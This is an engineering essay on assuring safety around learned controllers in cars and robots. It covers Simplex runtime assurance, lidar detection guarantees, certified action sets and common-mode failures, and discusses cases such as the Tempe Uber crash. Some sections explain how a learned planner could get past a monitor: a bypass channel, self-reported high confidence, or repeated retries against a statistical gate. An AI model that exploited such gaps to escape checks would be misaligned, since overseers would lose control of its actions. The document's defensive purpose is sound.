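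The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. By then it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the impact. Braking at its limit of 7 metres per second squared, if it had taken effect at once, would have cut the impact speed from about 63 to about 28 kilometres per hour. A measure meant to prevent false stops had removed a protection and left the operator to replace it, but the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

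### Synergistic Simplex

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy that uses learned outputs to reduce needless stops. A Simplex design is a form of runtime assurance in which a verifiable safety layer monitors a complex one. The new design extends Perception Simplex, in which a verified obstacle detector stops a car when the learned perception has missed an obstacle. The verified detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and provably finds any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. But it doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

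Synergistic Simplex connects the safety layer and the learned layer in both directions. Through the first link, if the learned planner proposes an action that breaks a safety constraint, the safety layer returns the constraint and requests another proposal. The car carries out the new action only if the safety layer verifies it, and otherwise brakes.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always selects a safe action, under three assumptions. First, the verifier never approves an unsafe action. Second, the car starts in a state where a safe action is available, and that action always leads to another such state. Third, the safety software stays within the conditions for which its designers validated it. This link obeys the restrict-only rule because it lets the learned planner try again without giving it any more authority.

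The second link lets the safety layer use learned outputs, although the restrict-only rule would normally forbid any that could prevent a stop. To decide which outputs are acceptable, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph with no loops. Each node is a function, and each arrow points from a function to one that depends on it and may inherit its faults. They classify each learned function by its relation to the learned obstacle detector, which the safety layer backs up.

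| Class | Relation to the learned obstacle detector | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No chain of arrows joins the two in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream | The obstacle detector depends on it | Preprocessing of sensor data | No, because one fault could reach both obstacle detectors |
| Downstream | It depends on the obstacle detector | Planning | No, because the link would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

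The main theorem covers an independent function such as lane detection. If the learned obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the probability of unsafe behaviour is zero, as in Perception Simplex.

If both fail, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the model still gives the risk. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes unsafe behaviour directly, for example by making the car drift. Let f₂ be the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing backs up the detector, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault also corrupts the safety layer. The probabilities of unsafe behaviour are then:

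- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂f₃) with Synergistic Simplex
- 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) with no safety layer

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but its size depends on f₃. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three values are 10%, 50.5% and 91%. If every lane fault corrupts the safety layer (f₃ = 1), the backup provides no benefit in this situation.

The experiments used the CARLA driving simulator, with TransFuser++, an existing driving network, as the learned layer. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignored the rest. Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present, so that the car drove as if it had seen nothing. They ran each setup ten times.

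| Setup | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in own lane: routes completed | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Mean time for completed routes, next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane detection | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

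No setup collided with the obstacle in the next lane. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, both safety designs failed to complete the route because each run ended when the car stopped. TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the first link separately in another simulator, nuPlan. There, the car replanned around the obstacle and finished in 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not tested both links in one system.

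The gain in completed routes is large, but ten runs without a collision are by themselves consistent with a collision probability as high as 26%, so the safety claim rests on the proof. The proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although it extends to obstacles moving away from the car.

### Whether lane detection is independent

The theorem also assumes that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this to the ordinary assumption that a car's brakes work. They argue that this added dependency doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a car that can't find its lane is dangerous anyway.

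This is true of a lasting lane fault, but less so of a short one. On a straight road, a one-second lane error might not change the car's path at all. But if the error wrongly places a stopped car in the next lane, the safety layer only releases the throttle where Perception Simplex would have braked. Manufacturers can also measure the failure rate of brakes by testing them, whereas the case for relying on lane detection here is that the task is comparatively mature. None of the experiments introduced a lane error.

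The two tests show that lane detection has received safety credit and therefore needs the corresponding assurance evidence. If engineers delete it and let the safety layer brake for everything, the system becomes Perception Simplex and keeps its guarantee. If lane detection instead sends its worst possible output, the car can hit an obstacle that the verified detector has detected.

"Independent" here also means only that neither function feeds the other, which is weaker than statistical independence. In TransFuser++, both outputs come from one network that receives the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or an error in the shared layers could affect both at once. Those layers are upstream of the obstacle detector, and the safety layer relies on them indirectly when it uses the lane output. This creates a dependency like the one that the rule against upstream functions is meant to prevent.

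The difference could be large. If each function fails in one image in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in one in a million. If half of the obstacle detector's failures coincide with a lane failure, both fail in one in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Bansal and colleagues assume that sensor faults do not occur and leave them to other methods, but this assumption does not cover errors inside the shared network. A safety layer could avoid the problem by taking the lane position from a surveyed map and a separate positioning system, if those had evidence of their own.

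### Reliance that grows without evidence

Even a source that passes both tests when it is installed can become necessary later, because people come to rely on it. In March 2018, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance hit a damaged crash barrier in Mountain View, California, at about 114 kilometres per hour, killing the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and probable distraction by a phone game among the causes. According to Computing's *Tesla in fatal 2018 crash didn't even brake, finds official report*, the car's systems were not designed to detect the barrier, so the car accelerated, gave no warning and did not brake.

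Safety depended on the driver's attention, which Autopilot was supposed to supplement. If a deletion test had removed Autopilot on the first day, an attentive driver would have remained. By the time of the crash, the driver had come to rely on Autopilot, which nobody had shown could handle this hazard.

A warning system creates a similar risk, because its silence can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the system has failed. *Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) summarises the Spanish investigation of a Spanair jet that crashed on take-off from Madrid in 2008, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, and the take-off warning did not sound. Spanair tested that warning only before the first flight of the day, although the manufacturer recommended a check before every flight. The investigators attributed the crew's missed checks to distraction, haste and habit. The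 warning was more than a supplement, since the aircraft was not allowed to fly with it out of order, but an untested supplement can fail just as silently.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study that came close to a deletion test on people. It covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose colonoscopy clinics introduced a computer program that marks possible polyps on the screen. After the introduction, the share of unassisted procedures in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared only the three months before the introduction with the three months after, so changes in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

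Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of a program of this kind. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, so the result is weaker for them. Together, the two studies suggest measuring reliance in each workplace rather than assuming it is present or absent.

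Software can also come to depend on an unassured source. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a blind corner at 1.0 metre per second, a speed from which it can stop in 0.25 metres, and its scanner can see a person there only at 0.5 metres. For a year, the detector's camera always slows the robot when someone is near. An engineer then raises the corner speed to 1.6 metres per second to save time, or retrains the planner on that year's logs and it starts taking the corner at that speed. The robot now needs 0.64 metres to stop. If the detector fails, the robot hits the person at about 0.75 metres per second, even though the safety argument has not changed.

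Engineers can check for this by repeating the deletion test, in simulation or on a closed floor, after every change to speeds, routes, staffing or the planner, and counting the scanner stops. If the scanner stops the robot once a day with the detector running and 30 times a day without it, the scanner's safety evidence should cover 30 stops a day.

### Why keep a source that earns no credit

A source given no safety credit can still prevent injuries. The robot hit the crouching worker because the scanner missed the worker's head until it was 0.7 metres away. If the camera's detector had already slowed the robot to 1.0 metre per second, the robot would have stopped in 0.25 metres. The safety argument still gives the detector no credit, because it may fail to detect a worker when it is needed.

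A supplement can also improve people's performance while it is running. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of procedures with the program, compared with 31.9% without it.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were supplemental sources in the Tempe car. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the self-driving system's developers disabled both because their radar could have interfered with the self-driving sensors. The NTSB told the US Senate that switching them off without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety redundancy. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming ideal sensors, and calculated that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, whereas the self-driving software's alert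 came 0.2 seconds before.

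## Independently assured sources: evidence that does not rest on the learned part

A backup such as the Volvo's braking system earns safety credit only if it keeps working whether the source it backs up is running, failing or producing wrong outputs, and someone can show that it does. Engineers call such a backup "independent", a word they use in three senses.

### Three senses of independence

A source is independent in operation if it has its own sensors, computing and power, so that a fault in the learned part cannot stop it or corrupt its inputs. It is independent in evidence if no step of its proof or test record assumes that the learned part is right. It is independently assessed if the people who judge the evidence did not build the system. Each kind can exist without the other two, as in these three versions of the warehouse robot:

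| Version of the robot | Its one kind of independence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The protective-field program has a proof that never mentions the person detector. It runs on the detector's computer, and its own programmers checked the proof. | Evidence | A dip in the power supply stops both |
| A second detector has its own camera, computer and battery. The same team trained it on images that the first detector had labelled. | Operation | It misses the workers that the first detector misses |
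| An outside laboratory approves the planner and the scanner together, on one computer, after a year without a collision. | Assessment | The record does not show how well the scanner would cope with a worse planner |

Some published designs resemble the second version. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a filter checks each action that a learned robot policy proposes. The filter relies on a critic, a network trained to score how safe an action is. If the filter finds no action that the critic accepts, it uses a learned fallback. Such a filter could run on a separate computer, but the evidence for it would still come from training. Gao and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that a learned check is well calibrated, covers the situations the robot will meet and answers in time.

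Designers can add separate hardware and outside assessors to almost any system, but independent evidence requires a design in which the backup works whatever the learned part does, including things nobody has seen it do. Runtime assurance is the usual way to achieve this.

### Monitor, switching condition and fallback

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity above Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the system as an example of runtime assurance in which the untrusted controller is a human. The steps are the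 same if it is a learned planner:

1. The primary controller proposes a command. Nobody has to show that the command is safe.
2. The monitor reads the robot's state and predicts what could happen before it can next intervene.
3. The switching condition compares the prediction with the safe set, which contains the states from which the fallback can still prevent harm.
4. If the robot could leave the safe set, the fallback takes over. For the warehouse robot, the fallback is full braking.
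5. The primary controller regains control once the robot is well inside the safe set. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is no longer on course to hit the ground.

This is the basic Simplex design. Other designs change the proposed command only as much as safety requires, instead of replacing it.

The safe set excludes states in which nothing bad has happened yet but a failure can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer stop in time. The warehouse robot is in the safe set if its distance to the obstacle is at least v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its braking rate.

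The monitor must also allow for its own delay. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), the monitor runs at a fixed interval Δ. It switches to the fallback if any command the primary controller could issue might take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. This allows one interval for the wait until the next check and one for the wait until the fallback runs.

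Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor runs every 0.05 seconds. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot covers 0.2 metres in two intervals and then needs 1.0 metre to stop, so the monitor must switch at 1.2 metres, which is the length of the protective field. At 1 metre per second, the robot could stop in 0.25 metres, but the planner might accelerate it at 2 metres per second squared during the two intervals. The robot would then cover 0.11 metres, reach 1.2 metres per second and need another 0.36 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 0.47 metres, even if the planner has never accelerated near an obstacle.

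Desai and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe set if three conditions hold. The fallback must be able to keep the robot in the safe set from any state in it. The monitor and both controllers must run at least once per interval Δ. The primary controller may regain control only in states from which no command could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. The proof treats the primary controller as a black box, except that engineers must know the full range of commands it can issue. It also assumes that the software estimating the robot's position is correct. Their example was a surveillance drone flying without wind among stationary, mapped obstacles.

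Desai and colleagues then flew the simulated drone for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The fallback took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback in time. If the two counts do not overlap, about a quarter of the necessary interventions came too late. The crashes do not disprove the theorem, because these runs broke its timing condition. They believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent the crashes, but they did not test one.

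*Towards Safe World Models* warns against using the same safety label for formal guarantees under a model, guarantees against disturbances of limited size, and results measured on hardware. A safety argument that cited only the drone's theorem would omit the drone's rate of one crash every three hours.

The fallback can also do harm if its inputs are wrong. If the F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added checks that stop Auto GCAS from starting a recovery when a supporting system has failed. The pilot then has no automatic protection, because the designers ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions.

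### No other route to the motors

A monitor cannot guard against commands that do not pass through it, even if its fallback is perfect. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* calls the learned part a generator and sets an explicit no-bypass rule for it. The robot carries out the generator's command if it belongs to the set that the gate has certified. Otherwise the fallback runs. The generator has no other channel to the actuators.

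Suppose a maintenance interface lets the planner bypass the gate and write directly to the motor controller in 1% of its decisions, and 10% of the planner's raw commands are unsafe. Then at least one decision in 1,000 is unsafe, however good the gate is.

The gate's own software can also contain a bypass. If the gate skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, a planner that always reports high confidence is never checked. Under the restrict-only rule, the gate may use confidence scores if they can only make it stricter. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) orders a family of filters by how conservative they are and uses a confidence score to adjust the filtering. Whatever the policy proposes, a more conservative filter never leaves a smaller safety margin than a less conservative one.

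A command can also bypass the check if the gate approved it for a situation that has since changed. Gao and colleagues describe giving each sequence of proposed actions a validity lease. When the lease expires, the gate withholds the remaining actions until it has checked them again.

### A speed limit from a detection proof

The monitor also needs a way to find obstacles without relying on the learned detector. Perception Simplex, the design that Synergistic Simplex extends, uses an older lidar algorithm whose limits engineers can calculate. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the full system, and *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) contains the original analysis of the algorithm.

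A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. For each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which must hit the ground in front of any obstacle, and works upwards. It calculates the slope of the line between each point and the one below it, which is 0° for a flat road and 90° for a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° between steps, the algorithm assigns that point and every point above it to an obstacle.

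If two neighbouring beams hit a vertical obstacle, the slope rises from 0° to 90° in two steps. At least one step is then 45° or more, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on the obstacle's height and distance. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping surfaces, inclined ground, measurement noise and obstacles that do not touch the ground, such as the body of a car above its wheels. For the main lidar on Waymo's test cars, the minimum height for guaranteed detection was below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the analysis to air taxis.

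The guaranteed detection distance sets a speed limit. Let D be that distance minus a safety margin, a the braking rate and L the longest delay before braking. The vehicle travels vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, and the total must not exceed D. The highest safe speed is therefore

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the warehouse robot, with D = 1.2 metres, a = 2 metres per second squared and L = 0.1 seconds, the limit is 2 metres per second. With a full load, a falls to 1.25 metres per second squared and the limit falls to 1.6 metres per second. The formula would have exposed the mistake in the protective field if somebody had entered the loaded robot's braking rate.

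Bansal and colleagues simulated a car with a braking rate of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high. The maximum safe speed was 17.71 metres per second (about 64 kilometres per hour). This implies a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres. At 100 metres, the beams are too far apart to guarantee enough hits on an obstacle that low.

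The assumed delay of 10 milliseconds was too short. In the paper's own timing tests, the safety layer took up to 38.4 milliseconds to detect obstacles and up to 9.8 milliseconds to respond to faults, or about 48 in total. With this delay, the speed limit falls to about 17.4 metres per second. The change is small because braking accounts for most of the car's stopping distance.

Weather matters much more. Bansal and colleagues estimate that dense fog cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 100, which would reduce the simulated sensor's range to 1 metre. Its lowest beam first reaches the ground at 3.9 metres, so the guarantee would no longer apply at any speed.

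The proof also covers only the separation of ground from obstacles, not the algorithm's later steps, which group points together and remove noise. Bansal and colleagues tested the whole algorithm on recordings from 16 clear-weather drives. By their automatic criteria, it found 7,402 of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. They inspected the other 163 by eye and concluded that 153 had oversized labels and that the remaining 10 were one vehicle, split into two boxes in consecutive frames. They therefore counted no missed obstacles. But many of the 7,565 are repeated views of the same vehicles, so the effective sample is smaller.

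Another test made the learned layer of a simulated car miss a vehicle ahead, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and distances from 10 to 100 metres. Below the speed limit meant to keep the car slow enough for braking to work, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, the car had more collisions than one that braked immediately. The simulated safety layer did not enforce the limit, so these runs tested the braking but not the limit itself.

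The guarantee covers only the learned layer's failure to detect a stationary obstacle. If the learned layer detects a deer and drives at it anyway, the safety layer does not intervene. Bansal and colleagues chose this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the safety layer cannot judge which is worse. The evidence for the safety layer therefore does not cover errors by the learned planner.

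### Ten tries at a 5% test

A gate can check proposals statistically instead of calculating exact limits. It might simulate each proposed path and reject it if a collision looks likely, with at most a 5% chance of admitting any given unsafe path. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves that this 5% figure can be badly misleading.

Suppose every path the planner can propose from the robot's current position is unsafe, and the gate rejects each one with 95% probability, independently of the others. If the planner proposes a new path after each rejection, the chance that the gate admits an unsafe path within ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Within 50 tries it is about 92%. This can happen without an adversarial planner, because many learned planners generate several candidates and use the first, or the best, that passes.

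The risk from retrying depends on how the errors are related. If the gate makes the same error on every path, retrying adds no risk. In the worst case, where no two errors happen together, the risk is 5% times the number of tries, so it reaches 100% after 20 tries.

The remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Before evaluating any proposal, the gate calculates a set of permitted actions and guarantees at most a 5% chance that the set contains any unsafe action. The planner can then execute an unsafe action only if the set contains one, however many times it tries. Since a hostile planner will find any unsafe action in the set, the worst-case probability of executing one equals the probability that the set contains one. The paper proves that controlling this probability is necessary and sufficient for a bound that holds for every planner.

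The gate can build such a set by estimating a region that very probably contains the true state (the robot's position and speed, and the positions of people) and permitting only actions that are safe for every state in that region. All proposals then share a single source of error, the chance that the true state is outside the region.

The region has to cover all the measurements jointly. If it combines 13 independent measurements, each with a 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain their true values only 51% of the time. Widening each interval from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard errors restores 95% coverage for the whole region, even if the measurements are not independent.

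Even a correctly certified 5% is far too high for a single decision, because the risks of successive decisions add up. A robot that decides 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so each could have a risk of only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ if the total is to stay within the upper limit of PL d. The paper avoids this sum by using a region that contains the true state throughout the whole run with a stated probability. If the check involves no randomness, the total risk is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the true state leaves the region at any time and η is the remaining risk in the design of the fallback. Both must still be tiny, and the theorem does not show how to achieve that. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

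### Two states that look the same

Certifying sets does not help if the sensors cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. If a worker on a ladder leans out over an aisle, above the plane of the laser scanner and clear of the floor, the scanner gives the same reading as it does for an empty aisle. The gate must then make the same decision in both cases, even though full speed is safe only when the aisle is empty.

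The second theorem in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* puts numbers on this. Let α be the chance that the gate permits full speed when the worker is there, and β the chance that it refuses full speed when the aisle is empty. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

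With the scanner alone, δ is 0, so a gate that permits full speed at most 1% of the time when the worker is present must refuse it at least 99% of the time when the aisle is empty. If a depth camera raises δ to 0.9, the gate must still refuse full speed in an empty aisle at least 9% of the time. The theorem applies to any gate, whether its software is learned or fixed, and more readings do not help if they are always the same with and without the worker.

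Designers can also ban ladders from robot aisles and show that the ban works, so the dangerous case cannot arise. They can limit the robot to a speed that is safe in both cases, or use the fallback. Each of these options reduces speed or convenience. Adding a sensor that can detect the worker increases δ, but the gate's evidence then has to include that sensor.

### Replacing the learned part without a new safety argument

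Hobbs and colleagues state that the verification of a runtime assurance system "does not need to be repeated when changes are made to the primary controller". The bound in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* holds for any generator, including an adversarial one with access to the gate's certified set, and even if the generator is replaced during a run.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is more cautious. It calls for any change to a policy, monitor or backup controller to be followed by joint checks of detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible.

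The two positions are compatible, because the proofs hold only under conditions that a new planner can break without any change to the gate:

- **Timing.** A larger network may take processor time from the monitor or the fallback if they share a computer, as in Desai and colleagues' crashes.
- **State estimates.** Engineers may have measured the error of the position estimate on logs of the old planner, which took corners slowly. If the new one turns sharply and the wheels slip, the error may be larger. A bound based only on the physical limits of sensor noise does not have this problem.
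- **Commands.** The new planner may issue commands outside the range that the monitor's prediction assumes, unless fixed code limits them.
- **The fallback.** A worse planner triggers it more often. The theorem requires η to cover even a planner that triggers the fallback constantly, but a figure based on the old planner's one stop a day does not.

The proof of the gate remains valid when the planner changes, but engineers have to check that the proof's conditions still hold. They can avoid most of these checks by giving the gate its own computer, using fixed code to limit the commands, and calculating the fallback's risk for the worst-case planner from the start. Evidence for the gate is therefore easier to keep independent of the planner when the gate also operates independently of it.

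The theorem also covers only a single gate. If a robot had separate gates for its wheels and its lifting arm, engineers would have to recalculate the combined risk.

A new planner may also fail in ways that the gate was not designed to prevent. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, fed a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel budget, and ran each protection method 108 times. A Simplex gate that checked only driving safety, such as the distance to other cars, detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73% and reduced the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

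These are measurements, and no theorem supports the wider monitor. A skipped checkpoint is mainly an inconvenience, but a warehouse area may be restricted because people work there on foot. If the gate does not check for restricted areas, the safety argument relies on the learned planner to stay out of them.

Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in a system, not to remove the need for any confidence in its primary controller.

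### Safe-ROS: separate by design, shared in the prototype

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied these ideas to a small wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear waste stores. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used set of tools through which a robot's programs exchange messages. The robot navigates with standard ROS packages, which estimate its position and plan its path by probabilistic methods. A separate safety system has one rule, which is that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

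The safety system is a very short program that reasons explicitly from beliefs to actions. If it believes the robot is too close to something, it orders a stop. Another program, the interceptor, acts as the gate. It normally forwards the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels, but after a stop order it replaces them with zero.

Benjumea and colleagues wanted the safety system and the navigation software to be independent, diverse and segregated, ideally with different computers and redundant sensors. With limited resources, they built a prototype in which both share the robot, its lidar and its computer. The safety system gets its distances from the same processed lidar messages as the navigation software, so an error in that processing reaches both. The two programs are more separate later in the chain, where the safety program runs outside ROS and is written in a different language,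 which gives some protection against shared programming mistakes.

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove that whenever the safety program believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. They also proved that the interceptor replaces or forwards commands correctly. Neither proof assumes that the navigation software works.

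Both proofs establish less than the safety rule requires, because the tool could not express deadlines and the proofs therefore use "eventually" where the rule says "immediately". Timing is critical at such a short distance. By the speed formula above, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is travelling below about 0.3 metres per second.

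The program also adds the belief that the robot has stopped as soon as it orders the stop, so the proof would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The supervisor in *CRAFT* is designed to avoid this mistake.

The interceptor proof covers a model of its logic, not the Python program that runs on the robot. In the model, a stop order takes effect when the next speed command arrives. If the navigation software crashed and sent no more commands, the last one could stay in force unless the wheels' own controller stopped the wheels after a period without commands. The proof also does not rule out another program on the robot sending commands directly to the wheels.

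Benjumea and colleagues then tested the system in simulation and in a laboratory, where they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit. In simulation, it stopped so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings to keep its planned paths away from obstacles. They do not report the number of trials or the stopping distances, so the tests give no failure rate to compare with a PL or SIL grade.

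The researchers wrote the safety program, chose the property to prove and did the verification themselves, as is normal for a research prototype. An outside assessor could have accepted both proofs as correct and still asked why neither includes a stopping time.

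## Diversely assured sources: protection against shared mistakes

Suppose the warehouse robot gets a second stop system, a radar from another manufacturer with its own computer, battery, programmers and outside assessor. Neither the radar nor the laser scanner relies on the other, so both are independently assured. But both manufacturers worked from the same requirements document, which gives the braking rate of an empty platform, so both systems trigger a stop at 1.2 metres. With a full load the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop. Both systems work as their assessors approved, but the robot is still moving at 1 metre per second when it hits a person standing at the edge of the field.

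Even if the evidence for each source holds regardless of what the other source does, it can still depend on something both sources share. Diverse assurance adds the claim that one mistake is unlikely to defeat both sources. That claim only makes sense for a particular mistake. For example, a radar and a laser scanner are diverse with respect to steam, but not with respect to a wrong braking rate.

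Sources can share a clock as well as a requirements document. Suppose two programs compare each sensor reading's timestamp with the site's time server and discard any reading more than 0.1 seconds old. If the server falls half a second behind, both programs accept readings up to 0.6 seconds old. In 0.6 seconds the robot travels 1.2 metres, the whole length of its protective field. Both programs would catch this fault if they also rejected readings stamped later than the server's time.

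Identical copies share almost everything, so one mistake can make them all fail together. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, describe how the Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because its backup navigation unit ran the same software as the active unit, and the same numeric overflow shut both down. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei, which disabled the spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. That software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without showing the fault.

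### What each kind of difference removes

| Difference in | Example on the warehouse robot | Shared cause it removes | What can still defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Laser scanner and contact bumper | Conditions that blind one way of sensing, such as steam | A wrong braking rate |
| Technology | Stop logic in software and in a relay circuit | A flaw in one processor or operating system | One sensor that feeds both |
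| Algorithm | Two methods of finding obstacles in the same laser data | An error in one method | An error in the laser data |
| Data | Detectors trained on images from different sites, labelled by different firms | A gap or labelling error in one collection | People who are rare at every site |
| Team | Two groups that write the field program separately | One programmer's slips and misreadings | An error in the document both groups received |
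| Specification | One requirement for a field length, another for a maximum contact speed | A wrong figure or missing case in one document | A hazard that nobody considered |
| Evidence | A proof about the program, and braking tests with a loaded robot | A false assumption behind one line of evidence | An assumption behind both |

Separate teams are easy to arrange, but they can lose their independence. When Boeing developed the 7J7, the project that led to the flight controls of the 777, its teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that their independence could not be restored. Most of the diversity in the 777's flight computers comes from three different processors and their compilers. Teams can also share habits of thought. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite a study of more than a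 century of measurements of physical constants, in which laboratories around the world overstated the accuracy of their results even though they checked each other's work.

Aviation engineers also use the term "data diversity" for running identical programs on readings from different sensors. This protects against faults triggered by only a few exact input values, but it fails when all the sensors correctly measure the same unusual situation. Ashmore and colleagues describe a front-line military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft coasted through the restart without the pilot noticing. Different sensors on the airframe would have measured much the same speed.

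The table cannot be turned into a dissimilarity score. According to the civil aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two programs are, so they add dissimilarity to careful development and do not use it as a reason to develop less carefully. Airbus took the same approach with the A320, developing four different programs for the flight control computers and holding each to the strictest standard of the time.

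### Pairs that look more diverse than they are

Two person detectors with different network designs, trained on the same images, differ in algorithm but not in data. The difference helps if one design has a weakness of its own, such as with small figures in the distance, but not with the workers in yellow vests, because the training images show no such workers. In *GURU*, a description of their company's control system, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) warn that a second model used as a checker often shares the training lineage and blind spots of the model it checks. *Towards Safe World Models* likewise argues that a learned simulator's evaluation of a robot policy is less useful the more the simulator has in common with the policy.

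Adding detectors does not protect against mistakes they share. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study panels of AI reviewers that must approve changes to a computer system, and count the fewest separate faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve a bad change. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of them rely on the same stale data feed, one fault is enough. They prove that extra reviewers never increase this number as long as three approvals are enough. Five detectors voting on images from one camera have the same weakness.

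The number of faults needed to mislead all the reviewers also depends on how far back engineers trace the dependencies. If two reviewers query different interfaces, misleading both seems to take two faults. If someone then notices that both interfaces read from one database, the number drops to one. Finding a shared cause can only lower the count, so any claim of diversity is provisional.

A camera and a lidar use different physical principles. The camera records ambient light and the lidar times its own laser pulses, so the lidar still works in darkness when the camera doesn't. But both need light to cross the air between the robot and the person, and fog scatters it. Bansal and colleagues estimate that dense fog cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 100, which would leave the lidar little to contribute just when the camera needs a backup. A radar would be a better backup in fog, since radio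 waves pass through it with little loss.

Fog is dangerous only if it makes both sensors report a clear aisle. If the lidar instead reports that its range has fallen to two metres, the arbiter can slow the robot. Engineers therefore have to check whether the shared cause reaches both sources and what each source outputs when it does.

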